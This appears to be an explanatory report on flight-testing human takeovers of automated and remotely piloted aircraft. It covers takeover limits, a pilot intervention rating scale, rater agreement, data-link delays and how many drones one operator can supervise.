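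The safety pilot watched for traffic while an engineer in the right seat ran the test. The team thought this was safer than sending up a lone test pilot, who would have had too much to monitor. Staff on the ground could see the flight data and call the cockpit if they noticed a problem.

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes about 200 hours of tests by Ribbit, a Canadian company, in another two-seater. During an automatic takeoff, the crew monitored the speed, the engine, the aircraft's position on the runway and the distance left, while listening to the radio and looking for obstacles. The safety pilot kept a hand over the disengage switch during takeoff and landing, and moved it away in cruise. Keeping a hand over the switch shortens reaction time, so takeover times from such flights are a best case for pilots in service.

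### Setting the limits for a takeover

Testers should set numerical limits for a takeover in advance, because a pilot's sense that something is wrong can mislead. Ribbit's pilots became uneasy when the nose dropped suddenly after takeoff, even when the movement was safe. They also tolerated larger and faster test manoeuvres when they were flying than when the automation was, although they knew it had finer control. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the crew's trust from what five people reported after watching recordings, so the explanation for the crew's behaviour is less certain than the behaviour itself.

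Some takeovers have nothing to do with safety. A Ribbit pilot might taxi by hand because the automation accelerated and braked too gently. Testers should log such takeovers separately, or the automation will look more dangerous than it is.

Machines that have taught themselves to fly are especially likely to behave in unfamiliar ways. In 2025, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School let AI agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, to evade simulated missiles. According to Aerospace America, one agent tried to turn left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The crew were to take over once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Taking over whenever a manoeuvre looked strange would have defeated much of the test's purpose.

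No pilot could watch every limit on an aircraft like the X-62A. The Air Current reports that automatic "safety trips" monitor more than 200 of them. The pilot still has to be ready to take control at any time. In the flight test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, such trips are a second automatic safeguard, and the safety pilot is the last safeguard.

A takeover limit has to leave the pilot time to respond. In the approach example, the pilot must act by 180 ft to level off at 100 ft. If the safety pilot needs two seconds to respond and the disconnect takes another 0.1 seconds, an aircraft descending at 30 ft/s loses 63 ft in the meantime, so the limit must be at least 243 ft. A normal approach also passes through that height, but at about 12 ft/s, so a workable rule would be to take over if the aircraft is below 250 ft and descending faster than 20 ft/s.

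*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) proposes an alert that tells the pilot when to abort less predictable manoeuvres. The researchers use simulated flights to learn which situations soon lead to a safety violation. They set the alert threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps the error rate below a chosen level as long as new flights resemble the simulated ones. That condition is hard to guarantee in flight testing, where the aircraft may behave in ways nobody has simulated.

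### Rehearsing and checking the takeover

The X-62A crews rehearsed in a simulator, where they watched the agents perform the manoeuvres they would later fly. The Pipistrel team also checked the disconnects before every flight. The safety pilot had several ways to regain control:

1. Press a button that tells the software to release the controls.
2. Press a red button on the panel that releases them directly, without the software.
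3. Switch off power to the whole automatic system.
4. Overpower the motors by hand.
5. Fire the aircraft's parachute, if it is high enough.

Each method still works if the ones above it fail. A single button would have been much weaker protection, because one software fault could both send the aircraft off course and disable the button. The normal disconnect always worked, so the team never had to overpower the motors.

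The team first tested automatic landings at a safe height, using an imaginary runway. This showed that the software followed the right sequence, but not how the aircraft would behave close to the ground, where the air under the wings changes its handling. The crew then flew real approaches and broke them off at lower and lower heights, which also gave them practice at taking over. They flew a full landing only when they felt confident, in light winds on the longest and widest runway in Slovenia. The team still rated the remaining risk as medium.

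Testers can also check automatic safety limits by having a pilot deliberately push against them. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a human pilot did this in the X-62A while software blended in corrections. The software completed all 14 planned tests. This is good evidence about the limits, but it does not show how quickly a safety pilot would take over if the limits failed.

### The Pilot Intervention Rating Scale

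After a takeover, testers need to record how much it mattered. Robert Joslin, a former military and FAA test pilot who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, argues that they have no standard way to do so. Joslin (2026), in *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale for Identifying and Categorizing Pilot Contributions*, presented a six-point scale that an observer can fill in during the flight and bring to the debriefing. The version in Defense Acquisition Magazine works as a decision tree:

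1. Did the pilot intervene? If not, the card classes the situation as normal, with no consequences.
2. Without the intervention, could the flight have continued using normal procedures? If so, it is Level 1.
3. If not, would the aircraft or anyone's safety have been in danger? If not, it is Level 2. If so, it is Level 3.
4. Did the pilot use an existing procedure or improvise? An existing procedure gets the odd score and improvisation the even one. Adapting a procedure counts as improvising.

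| Level | What the pilot avoided | Existing procedure | Improvised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: normal | Inconvenience only | 1 | 2 |
| 2: abnormal | Minor damage or minor injury | 3 | 4 |
| 3: emergency | Major damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |

Joslin adds a rule that overrides the tree. Any intervention during takeoff, departure, approach or landing is rated Level 3, as is any that involves a possible collision or an unusual attitude. A small correction 50 ft above the ground would therefore count as preventing an emergency.

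The format comes from two scales that test pilots have used for decades. The Cooper-Harper scale, which George Cooper and Robert Harper published in a 1969 NASA report, rates how well an aircraft handles. The pilot answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the aircraft is controllable, and arrives at a score from 1 to 10. A score of 10 means the pilot would lose control during part of the required operation. The Bedford scale uses similar questions to rate workload from 1 (insignificant) to 10 (the pilot had to abandon the task).

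Pilots using those scales rate a task they have just flown, but a rater using Joslin's scale has to judge what would have happened without the intervention, which is harder. The Cooper-Harper scale also separates acceptable aircraft from unacceptable ones, whereas a 5 on Joslin's scale does not show whether the design should fail the evaluation.

The numbers on all three scales rank interventions but don't measure how much they differ. If an aircraft has one intervention rated 1 and another rated 5, the average is 3, the score for an abnormal event, even though no such event took place. Testers should report how many interventions received each score.

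### The trial on safety reports

Flight-test records are often proprietary, so Joslin tried the scale on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA database of voluntary reports from pilots and others. A search for "automation" and "intervention" and related words returned 139 reports, going back to the 1980s. *Application of a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale to Aviation Safety Reporting System* lists 35 as relevant. Joslin excluded cases in which pilots corrected their own mistakes or each other's, or in which pilots and air traffic controllers corrected one another.

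The scores ran from 1 to 5. The abstract describes most of them as high, corresponding to an emergency, but in the talk Joslin described a roughly even split between emergency and normal interventions. These descriptions don't fit together well, so the distribution is unclear. No report scored 6, although Joslin introduced the scale with two emergencies in which the crew had to improvise: the Hudson River ditching and the 1989 crash landing at Sioux City after a total loss of hydraulics.

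The score for a speed violation can depend on whether the rater imagines other traffic, even though Joslin calls the criteria objective and told the audience that "a five is a five is a five". In one report, the aircraft reached 270 knots at 7,000 ft, where the US limit is 250, and Joslin scored it 1. But when a listener asked about speed violations, Joslin replied that the answer depended on the circumstances, because an aircraft that is too fast might be catching up with another. The collision rule would then put the same event in Level 3.

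The level definitions also conflict. The article defines an abnormal condition as one in which nobody's safety is in danger, yet Level 2 covers interventions that avoided minor injuries. Two careful raters could therefore assign different levels to an intervention that avoided a minor injury.

### Rating one report step by step

*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) summarises a report that shows how much judgement the scale requires. An airliner had a fault in a flight-control computer before takeoff. The crew misread the list of equipment that an aircraft may fly without, and departed in an unsafe aircraft. On final approach, the first officer's switch failed to disconnect the autopilot. The captain, whose controls still worked, took over and landed.

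A rater could proceed as follows:

1. **Did a pilot intervene?** Yes, because the captain took over from the autopilot. But the crew's own mistake had put them in this position, so a strict rater might exclude the report altogether.
2. **Could the flight have continued normally?** No, because the first officer could not disconnect the autopilot to land by hand.
3. **Was anyone in danger?** The rule on approaches makes this Level 3. Without that rule, a rater might choose Level 2, since the captain's switch worked all along.
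4. **Was there a procedure?** Pilots routinely hand control to each other, which suggests a 5. Chandra and colleagues call the switch a quick workaround, which suggests a 6.

The most defensible score is 5, but a rater could also justify giving a 6 or leaving the report out. A rater who had not heard of the approach rule could justify a 3 or 4.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Joslin's article, talk and abstract contain no measure of how often different raters agree. To find out, two people should rate the same reports without seeing each other's scores. The raw percentage of agreement is too generous, because two people who often choose the same level will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

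kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters assign levels to 100 reports:

| | Second rater: Level 1 | Second rater: Level 2 | Second rater: Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: Level 1** | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| **First rater: Level 2** | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| **First rater: Level 3** | 5 | 5 | 40 |

They agree on 20 + 10 + 40 = 70 reports. Each rater uses Level 1 for 30% of reports, Level 2 for 20% and Level 3 for 50%. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.5² = 38%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 0.52, so the raters achieve about half of the possible improvement over chance.

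That would be a weak basis for comparing two aircraft. If one had six Level 3 interventions and the other had nine, the difference could easily come from who did the rating. Kappa would also be uncertain with only 35 reports; its 95% range would be roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, while weighted kappa gives partial credit when raters choose neighbouring levels. If a one-level disagreement counts half as much as a two-level disagreement, weighted kappa here is 0.57.

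The choice of reports matters too. If both raters put 90% of reports in Level 3, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.44. A more even mix of levels would better test whether raters can tell them apart. The set should also include reports that ought to be excluded, since raters may disagree about whether to exclude them.

High agreement between raters would not make their scores correct. The rule that puts every approach in Level 3 probably makes raters more consistent, but it does this by giving a trivial correction and a narrow escape the same level.

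### What the score leaves out

The scale grades the consequence the pilot avoided, not how well the pilot performed. In the wrong descent, a pilot who pulls up after three seconds and one who pulls up just before the deadline both score 5 if they follow the normal procedure.

Failures that nobody corrects are a bigger problem. If a pilot never notices the descent, there is no intervention to rate, and the tree leads to "normal" with no consequences. In the earlier example, where 34 of 40 pilots caught the failure, the cards would show 34 interventions but would omit any pilot who did nothing.

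Needless interventions can distort the record in the opposite direction. A pilot who takes over from a healthy autopilot on approach could score 5 for preventing an emergency when none was developing. Joslin, writing in Defense Acquisition Magazine, therefore asks testers to check whether each intervention was appropriate or reduced the safety margin. This check is essential, but the card does not contain the evidence needed for it.

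In a flight test, the aircraft's recorder can provide that evidence. Alongside each score, testers should record when the failure began, when the pilot acted, how close the aircraft came to its limit, and whether the automation was at fault. They should also search the recordings for times when the aircraft exceeded a limit but there is no matching card, to find failures that nobody corrected.

### What service records can and cannot show

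Reports from airline service contain more explanation than measurement. Chandra and colleagues, at the US transport department's Volpe Center, searched the NASA database for equipment problems between April 2021 and July 2022. They found 456 records, removed 128 with very short narratives, and read the rest in random order until they had 20 describing a malfunction that could affect control of the aircraft.

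Crews had trouble diagnosing the malfunction in about half of the 20 events, often because indications conflicted or came and went. They could rarely fix it in flight, so most diverted or turned back. Many found it hard to decide when to stop troubleshooting. Testers could use these findings to design more realistic failures, such as an autopilot fault that disappears for ten seconds and then returns.

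The same reports can't provide a response time or a miss rate. Pilots write them from memory, often without a second account, and seldom say how long each step took. The number of reports also doesn't indicate how common a problem is. In some of the 20 events, the crew noticed the malfunction before any alert, but Chandra and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many other crews missed similar early signs.

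Even a simple success rate depends heavily on which reports researchers choose. Chandra and colleagues found that checklists worked well in most of the events they studied, while an earlier study by Burian and Barshi found that checklists worked well in about 25% of 107 reports.

Investigation reports usually contain more detail, and they include failures that crews handled badly. *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, a 2025 MIT thesis by Perez Gago, analysed reports from around the world from 2000 to 2024. Crews responded appropriately more often in newer aircraft, but did poorly when instruments, fuel systems or automatic flight systems failed. Cockpit messages helped with electrical and hydraulic failures but made little difference for the other three. Autopilot failures are therefore worth testing even in a modern cockpit with an alert.

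The percentages in such studies apply only to events that someone investigated, and they depend on which crew actions the researchers consider appropriate. Chandra and colleagues describe a study by Roelen and Wever that compared crews' actions with the manufacturer's manual. If a crew followed different instructions from their airline's own manual, the researchers marked the crew as wrong.

Researchers also need to count uneventful flights to estimate how often crews cope. ALPA's *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), an article from the pilots' union, cites cockpit observations in which pilots managed malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. It also reports about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident between 2007 and 2016. These figures imply roughly 126,000 flights with a managed malfunction for each accident.

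That ratio shows how much of pilots' successful work is missing from accident statistics, but it does not mean pilots prevented 126,000 accidents. Chandra and colleagues describe the same 20% as flights on which a malfunction was a threat to managing the flight path, and many of those threats may have been minor. Dangerous autopilot failures are so rare that an observer could ride along for a whole career without seeing one. Airlines can instead look for these failures by searching recorded flight data for steep descents and large banks that crews did not report.

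## Testing remote operators and operators who supervise several aircraft

Remote operators have less time to intervene than pilots on board, because information and commands take time to travel between the aircraft and the ground. If they supervise several aircraft, they also have to be looking at the right one when a problem occurs. Testers can use the simulator methods described earlier, but must also measure the delays on the data link and how detection changes as the number of aircraft grows.

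### What changes on the ground

A pilot on board can feel the aircraft roll and hear the engine change, but a remote pilot has to rely on displays and alerts. Recognition times measured in a cockpit may therefore be too short for the same failure in a remotely piloted aircraft. A remote control station is easier to simulate than a cockpit, because it is a desk with screens that a simulator can reproduce almost exactly.

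The data link can also drop out completely, which makes intervention impossible. If the link is down 0.1% of the time, about one aircraft failure in 1,000 will begin during an outage. If outages usually last for minutes, even a perfect operator couldn't correct most of those failures. That alone would use up nearly all of Sherry and Bashatah's 0.1% limit. The true figure could be higher, because an electrical fault could disturb the autopilot and cut the link at once. The aircraft therefore needs a safe automatic response to a lost link. Testers should also interrupt the link in some trials to see how soon operators realise that their display is out of date.

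Operators may also hand aircraft to one another. Urban Air Mobility News says this can happen during take-off, landing, mechanical failures and in crowded airspace, and notes that handovers can coincide with excessive workload. If the wrong descent begins just as a ten-second handover starts, and each operator assumes the other is watching, the new operator has only four seconds before the deadline when the handover ends, minus the link delay. A trial should include failures that begin just before, during and just after a handover, and record who had the authority to act at each moment.

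### Subtracting the delays from the deadline

NASA measured the separate delays in 2019, when it flew a Tigershark, an uncrewed aircraft with a 22-foot wingspan, to test equipment for avoiding other traffic. The results come from NASA's *Flight Test Series 6 Results* (2020):

| Delay | How NASA measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Downlink | From the aircraft sending data to the ground network receiving it | Median 0.03 s, but over 2.2 s for about one message in 200 |
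| Pilot | From the alert to the first avoidance command | Depends on the alert |
| Uplink | From the pilot sending a command to the aircraft receiving it | Mean 1.86 s, standard deviation 0.69 s |
| Aircraft | Time to build up to the maximum rate of turn | Usually 4 to 6 s |

The uplink figure is for the avoidance command, which took the aircraft off its planned route. The command to return to the route took only 0.89 seconds on average, so testers should time the command the operator would use in the emergency. The standard for this equipment allows a total delay of two seconds. The average avoidance command only just met that limit, and many individual commands must have exceeded it.

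In the approach example, the correction has to reach the aircraft within 14 seconds of failure onset. Subtracting the uplink and downlink delays gives the time between the failure first appearing on the ground and the last moment when the operator can send the command:

| | Typical link | Slow link |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline at the aircraft | 14.0 s | 14.0 s |
| Downlink delay | 0.03 s | 2.2 s |
| Uplink delay | 1.86 s | 3.0 s |
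| Time left for the operator | 12.1 s | 8.8 s |

The slow uplink delay is the one that one command in 20 would exceed if delays followed a bell curve. The uplink and downlink will rarely be this slow at the same time, unless something such as interference affects both.

This calculation leaves out the aircraft's own delay because the 14-second deadline already allows for the control delay and the pull-up. Subtracting it again would make the operator's task look harder than it is. Link delays can also be counted twice. NASA timed the pilot from when the alert appeared on the ground to when the pilot sent the command, so its response times leave out both link delays. Response times measured entirely from the aircraft's recorder already include them.

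### Trials of remote pilots avoiding traffic

The best measurements of remote pilots come from NASA's work on detect-and-avoid systems, which replace the pilot's view out of the window. The system predicts whether another aircraft will come too close, called a loss of well clear, and shows the pilot which headings to avoid. In the 2019 flights, a loss of well clear with traffic that had no transponder meant coming within 2,200 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically at the same time. A *corrective* alert means the pilot should agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control, and a later *warning* alert means the pilot should manoeuvre at once.

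*UAS Integration in the NAS Flight Test 6* (Vincent, Rorie and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which seven military drone pilots who had never used the system flew the Tigershark from a ground station. Each encountered a real, crewed aircraft six times, at different angles and speeds. The pilots also answered routine questions in a chat window and talked to a retired controller who acted as air traffic control. A NASA safety pilot could take over if necessary.

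The pilots avoided a loss of well clear every time. They took longer to respond than pilots had in an earlier simulator trial with the same route and types of encounter:

| First alert, traffic without a transponder | Mean response in flight | Mean response in simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 13.25 s | 9.42 s |
| Warning | 8.00 s | 7.12 s |

Vincent and colleagues suggest that the pilots took more care to get the controller's approval in flight because they knew the aircraft was real. They got it before 70% of their manoeuvres in flight. NASA's two accounts give conflicting figures for the simulator, 36% and 61%, but both are lower than the figure for flight. The aircraft also closed on each other more slowly in flight, which left more time to talk. The extra four seconds the pilots took after a corrective alert therefore doesn't mean that they noticed it later.

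Pilots also turned further in flight, by 128 degrees on average compared with 90 in the simulator. These larger turns often put the other aircraft outside the simulated sensor's coverage, and in 41% of encounters it disappeared from the display before the conflict was over. A tester with only the simulator results would have underestimated this problem.

The perfect safety record applies to pilots who expect a conflict and have a working alert. The pilots had practised similar encounters that morning and knew that traffic would come. If the alert was unstable or did not appear, the researchers abandoned the encounter and flew a replacement. The prototype radar's range was too short, so the researchers simulated a radar with enough range by hiding accurate position data until the other aircraft came within 2.5 nautical miles.

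They chose that distance after simulator trials in which losses of well clear rose sharply at radar ranges of 2.0 and 1.5 miles. In a head-on encounter with a closing speed of 230 knots, a range of 2.5 miles gives about 33 seconds before a loss of well clear, but 1.5 miles gives only 18. An eight-second response and a two-second uplink would leave eight of those 18 seconds for the turn, and the Tigershark needs four to six seconds to reach its full rate of turn. The simulator assumed that the aircraft turned at full rate immediately, so its results made short radar ranges look safer than they are.

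NASA also flew scripted encounters in which a test pilot waited a fixed three seconds after a warning, or eight after a corrective alert, before responding. The seven drone pilots took an average of about five seconds longer after either alert. Even with the shorter, fixed delays, the aircraft was still in conflict at the end of 24 of the 60 manoeuvres that NASA analysed. The main reasons included the pilot's choice of heading and changes in the other aircraft's speed or direction.

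NASA's studies don't all stop timing a pilot's response at the same point. Fern (2017), in *Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations*, measures total response time up to the pilot's final avoidance command, while Vincent and colleagues stop at the first. If a pilot sends a turn at eight seconds and corrects it at 14, Fern's method gives a response time of 14 seconds and Vincent's gives eight.

### How long a silent failure waits to be seen

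An operator supervising several aircraft may be looking elsewhere when one of them fails. Suppose the wrong descent affects one of five aircraft and shows only on that aircraft's display. The operator looks at each display in turn for six seconds, so a full round takes 30 seconds.

One failure in five begins while the operator is looking at the right display. If the operator recognises it immediately, the wait is zero. In the other four cases, the wait is equally likely to be anything from zero to 24 seconds, averaging 12. The overall average is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 seconds, well within the 14-second deadline, but the wait exceeds 14 seconds in (24 − 14) ÷ 30, or one third, of all failures.

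Seeing the failure in time is not enough. If the operator needs three seconds to understand it and send a command, and the link takes another 1.9, the operator has to see it within 9.1 seconds. With five aircraft, that fails half the time:

| Aircraft | Average wait | Seen after 14 s | Seen too late to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 s | 0% | 16% |
| 4 | 6.8 s | 17% | 37% |
| 5 | 9.6 s | 33% | 50% |
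| 10 | 24.3 s | 67% | 75% |

Real operators don't scan this regularly. If the operator chose the next display at random from the other four, the average wait would rise to 16.8 seconds, and the wait would exceed 14 seconds for 41% of failures. If a failure takes a second to become visible, the wait is a second longer.

Shorter looks help only up to a point. If an operator supervising five aircraft looked at each display for three seconds instead of six, they would get to any failed aircraft within 12 seconds, but they would have half as long to judge whether a descent was abnormal. In the simple model of evidence described earlier, halving the time cuts sensitivity by about 30%. Testers should therefore measure both how often operators look at each aircraft and how often they recognise a failure when they do.

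### What alerts change

An alert can draw the operator's attention to the right aircraft before the operator would next have checked it. Monk, Rorie and colleagues tested this with 15 military drone pilots in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Each pilot flew one, three and five simulated Reapers, in varying order, for 40 minutes at a time. They sent the aircraft to circle over a series of sites for four or five minutes each, kept them clear of a closed area and talked to air traffic control.

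The main display showed full traffic information for only one aircraft at a time. Each aircraft also had a small panel with its alerts and the headings to avoid. When an alert sounded for an aircraft not on the main display, the pilot had to select that aircraft before sending a command. Each run contained six conflicts. In runs with three or five aircraft, two of the conflicts began at the same time.

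| Measure | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert, aircraft on main display | 12.7 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| One alert, another aircraft | – | 14.3 s | 15.5 s |
| Two alerts, aircraft on main display | – | 17.2 s | 17.0 s |
| Two alerts, the other aircraft | – | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |
| Losses of well clear | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time circling beyond the assigned period | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
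| Sites completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

When there was only one alert, the number of aircraft did not significantly affect response times. Selecting another aircraft added two or three seconds. When two alerts came together, pilots usually dealt with the aircraft on the main display first, and the other one waited about twice as long as it would have alone. Some pilots did not notice the second conflict until it became a warning and the alert sounded again. They asked for more distinct sounds when several aircraft were in conflict.

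Pilots avoided a loss of well clear in 99% of conflicts, but the trial can't show whether adding aircraft made losses more likely. If the conflicts were independent, zero losses in 86 conflicts would be compatible with a true loss rate of up to 3.4%, and two losses in 89 with a rate between 0.4% and 7%. Monk and colleagues also scheduled no conflicts during the urgent camera tasks, when pilots were probably busiest.

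Only one of the three losses came from a late response, and the pilot had five aircraft at the time. In the other two, the pilot avoided the traffic but then turned back too soon. Pilots could also forget an aircraft they had sent off course, because no sound signalled that the conflict was over. They switched to other aircraft during the manoeuvre, and the average time off course rose from 46 seconds with one aircraft to 70 seconds with five. A tester should therefore keep recording until every aircraft is safely back on its route. The tester should also check whether the operator sent each command to the intended aircraft.

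Performance suffered most on the tasks that had no alert. Pilots had to watch a timer to know when to move an aircraft on, and with five aircraft they were more than three and a half minutes late on average. This delay does not predict how long they would take to notice a dangerous descent, because it was harmless and they had been told to put safety first. But a failure that triggers no alert is more like the timer task than the traffic conflicts.

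Alerts also overlap more often as an operator supervises more aircraft. If each aircraft independently produces two alerts an hour, about one alert in 15 will be followed within 30 seconds by an alert from another aircraft when there are five aircraft, compared with about one in 60 when there are two. A shared software fault or a storm could make several aircraft fail together much more often than these rates. If that happened in the approach example and the operator needed 12 seconds for each aircraft, only the first would be corrected in time. A trial in which only one aircraft fails at a time does not test this case.

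### The delivery fleet with a hidden battery fault

The Pennsylvania State University simulation mentioned at the start tested whether checking more often helps catch silent failures in a cookie-delivery service with five electric drones. One drone had a degraded battery, and if nobody noticed, it would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight.

The simulated team included people and machines, each with limited capabilities. According to Neogi and colleagues, the researchers varied the number of team members, who did each task, who was responsible for it and who held which information. They also varied the timing and amount of monitoring. The computer created a monitoring task whenever one member had the authority to act and another was responsible for the result.

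Perfect detection was impossible partly because the check had to happen at the right moment with the right information. Suppose a dispatcher knows how far the next flight is, but only a technician can see the battery's charge. Neither can tell that the charge is too low for the flight until they share this information. If they check too early, the battery may still have enough charge, and if they check after take-off, it is too late to prevent the flight.

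The definition of a correct detection also mattered. If a battery is at 70% when a model of normal operation predicts 80%, the difference counts as a fault. But if the standard is completing the delivery and the next flight needs only 40%, an alarm is unnecessary. Testers need to choose the standard before scoring, because the same check can count as a success under one and a false alarm under the other.

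Monitoring added to each member's workload and to the information the team had to exchange. When members were busy, they put off checks until the checks came too late to help. A skipped check usually goes unnoticed because nothing is wrong, whereas delaying a delivery has an immediate effect. Neogi and colleagues suggest that new operations may need an equivalent of airline crew procedures, which explicitly require pilots to monitor.

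The simulation involved no people, and Neogi and colleagues give no detection rates, so it can't show how often real operators would miss a failure. It does identify conditions to vary in a human trial, especially workload and the timing of checks. Amy Pritchett, who led the team, argues in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026) that aviation makes people responsible for watching for rare failures, a job they are fundamentally bad at.

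### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Published limits on how many aircraft one operator can supervise range from about three to 100, largely because the operators were doing different jobs. Most of Monk and colleagues' pilots navigated by hand and found that three aircraft were about as many as they could comfortably manage. In NASA work described by Aerospace America, operators shown mock-up screens for ten aircraft said they would pay much less attention to the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new display. They based this conclusion on mock-ups, and in the accompanying flights each person monitored only one drone.

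One operator seems able to supervise more aircraft when the fleet is more automated. Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* that the number of delivery drones had only a small effect on workload, and that other visual and mental demands mattered more. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes research in which one person oversaw 100 vehicles, provided the workload was managed. Neither result shows that the operator would spot a silent failure. Looking at 100 displays for six seconds each would take ten minutes. A manufacturer that wants credit for human intervention should test the largest fleet it plans to allow, with the failure it is relying on the operator to catch.

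### Current rules

US rules still treat one person flying several aircraft as an exception. ASSURE (2021), an FAA-funded research group, examined small-drone rules that forbid it without a waiver, and according to Neogi and colleagues, the FAA was still granting waivers case by case in May 2025. In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. DRONELIFE's *NASA Working Group Targets Autonomous Multi-Aircraft UAS Operations* (2026) reports that a NASA-sponsored group was still working to make multi-aircraft operations routine in February 2026. Larger aircraft also need certification. Aerospace Testing International reports that Reliable Robotics, which has flown a Cessna Caravan with nobody aboard, needs approval for its traffic avoidance, data link, control station and emergency procedures. In the European Union, drone operations outside the low-risk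 "open" category generally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, unless they fit a standard scenario, so an operator flying several aircraft usually has to justify that particular operation.

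## Why results differ between aircraft, and how to make them comparable

A manufacturer can safely use results from one aircraft for the next only if the factors that shaped them stay the same. In their 2024 review for the FAA, Cardosi and colleagues concluded that the more specific a finding about pilots is, the less widely it applies. Surprise probably slows pilots down in most cockpits, but a mean response time of 4.12 seconds may hold in only one. Cardosi and colleagues also found few published response times to compare, because manufacturers treat their data on response times and error rates as proprietary.

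### Electric aircraft with different controls

The problem is especially acute for electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft (eVTOLs), which companies are developing as air taxis. Because the pilot flies through a computer, the designer can choose what each movement of the controls does. Neogi and colleagues compare three schemes:

| Scheme | What the lateral control sets | What the longitudinal control sets |
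|---|---|---|
| Conventional lift-plus-cruise | Sideways speed near the hover, then bank angle, then roll rate as the aircraft speeds up | Forward speed, then pitch angle, then pitch rate |
| Unified | The same as in the conventional scheme | Forward speed, then acceleration |
| EZ Fly | Rate of turn at every speed | A change from the commanded forward speed |

Suppose a faulty hover mode lets the aircraft drift right, towards a building. A pilot used to the conventional scheme would move the lateral control left to slide away. In EZ Fly the same movement turns the aircraft, because a different control sets its sideways speed. Testers might record the same response time in both aircraft, although only the pilot of the conventional one has corrected the drift.

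The physical controls vary as well. In *Evaluation of Novel eVTOL Aircraft Automation Concepts*, Feary, Kaneshige and colleagues describe layouts that range from a stick, a lever and pedals to one stick that controls pitch, roll, yaw and height. They also simulated an eVTOL that responds quickly above about 60 knots, where its propeller and its wing and tail surfaces can control it. It responds more slowly near the hover, because the computer has to change the speed of eight lifting rotors.

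A pilot has less time to act when the aircraft responds slowly to the controls or pulls up gently. In the approach example, the aircraft took 0.8 seconds to respond and pulled up at 0.25 g, so the pilot had 14.0 seconds to act. If an eVTOL took two seconds to respond and pulled up at 0.1 g, its pilot would have only 10.0 seconds. A pilot who acted after 12 seconds would be in time in the first aircraft but too late in the eVTOL. Anyone who uses response times from another aircraft therefore has to recalculate the deadline for their own.

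Existing eVTOL studies are hard to compare because they differ in so many ways. Neogi and colleagues describe three teams in one NASA programme. One studied a remote operator of small delivery drones, another an airline transport pilot flying passengers with the conventional control scheme, and the third an operator on board an air taxi that could have either the unified or the EZ Fly control scheme. Each choice was sensible for the team's question, but if pilots in one project intervened sooner than in another, the cause could be the controls, the training or the mission.

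Feary and colleagues propose a set of test manoeuvres that any eVTOL could fly. They adapt a US Army helicopter standard, ADS-33, which defines each manoeuvre by what the mission requires, regardless of the aircraft's rotors and controls. The FAA has so far approved computer-controlled aircraft under special conditions written for each design's novel features, but Feary and colleagues doubt this can work for so many new designs. Common manoeuvres would also make outcomes easier to compare, because every aircraft would have to stay within the same limits.

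Even under common limits, some failures are harder to notice than others. If both aircraft in the approach example descend wrongly at 30 ft/s, the eVTOL pilot has four seconds less to act. Slowing the eVTOL's descent to about 25 ft/s would restore the 14-second deadline but make the failure harder to spot. Testers can match either the failure or the deadline, and should run both versions if they have the resources.

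### How each difference shows in the data

Each source of difference tends to leave its own pattern in the results:

| Source of difference | Typical pattern | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Some people are faster or slower in every scenario | Give each person several scenarios |
| Training and airline procedures | Crews from one airline act alike | Test several crews from each of several airlines |
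| Scenario | The same people slow down or miss more failures in one scenario | Vary the scenario on one aircraft |
| Displays and controls | People notice the same failure later, or use the wrong control | Change only the display or control in one simulator |
| Simulator or real flight | The same people take more or less care when the aircraft is real | Fly matching scenarios in both |
| Definitions of onset and response | Times change when testers recalculate them from the same recordings | Apply both definitions to every recording |
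| Software changes | Results shift between versions | Test the old and new versions side by side |

The causes of different results are easy to confuse in a small trial. If a tester compares one crew from each of two airlines, a difference could come from the airlines' procedures or from the four individuals. Cardosi and colleagues warn that even pilots from one airline with similar experience won't necessarily behave alike. Differences in definitions are the easiest to check because testers don't need new flights if they kept the recordings.

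Testers also need a way to judge whether two aircraft are similar enough to share results. Regulators make a related judgment when they allow pilots to fly two aircraft types on the same qualification. Cardosi and colleagues found only one useful article on the subject, a 1989 article by Braune. He looked for similarity in handling, crew procedures, cockpit layout, and controls and displays. Cardosi and colleagues add automated functions to his list, and these matter most for interventions. Two eVTOLs could match on everything in Braune's list and still differ in whether the autopilot warns the pilot before it disconnects.

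### What research on car drivers shows

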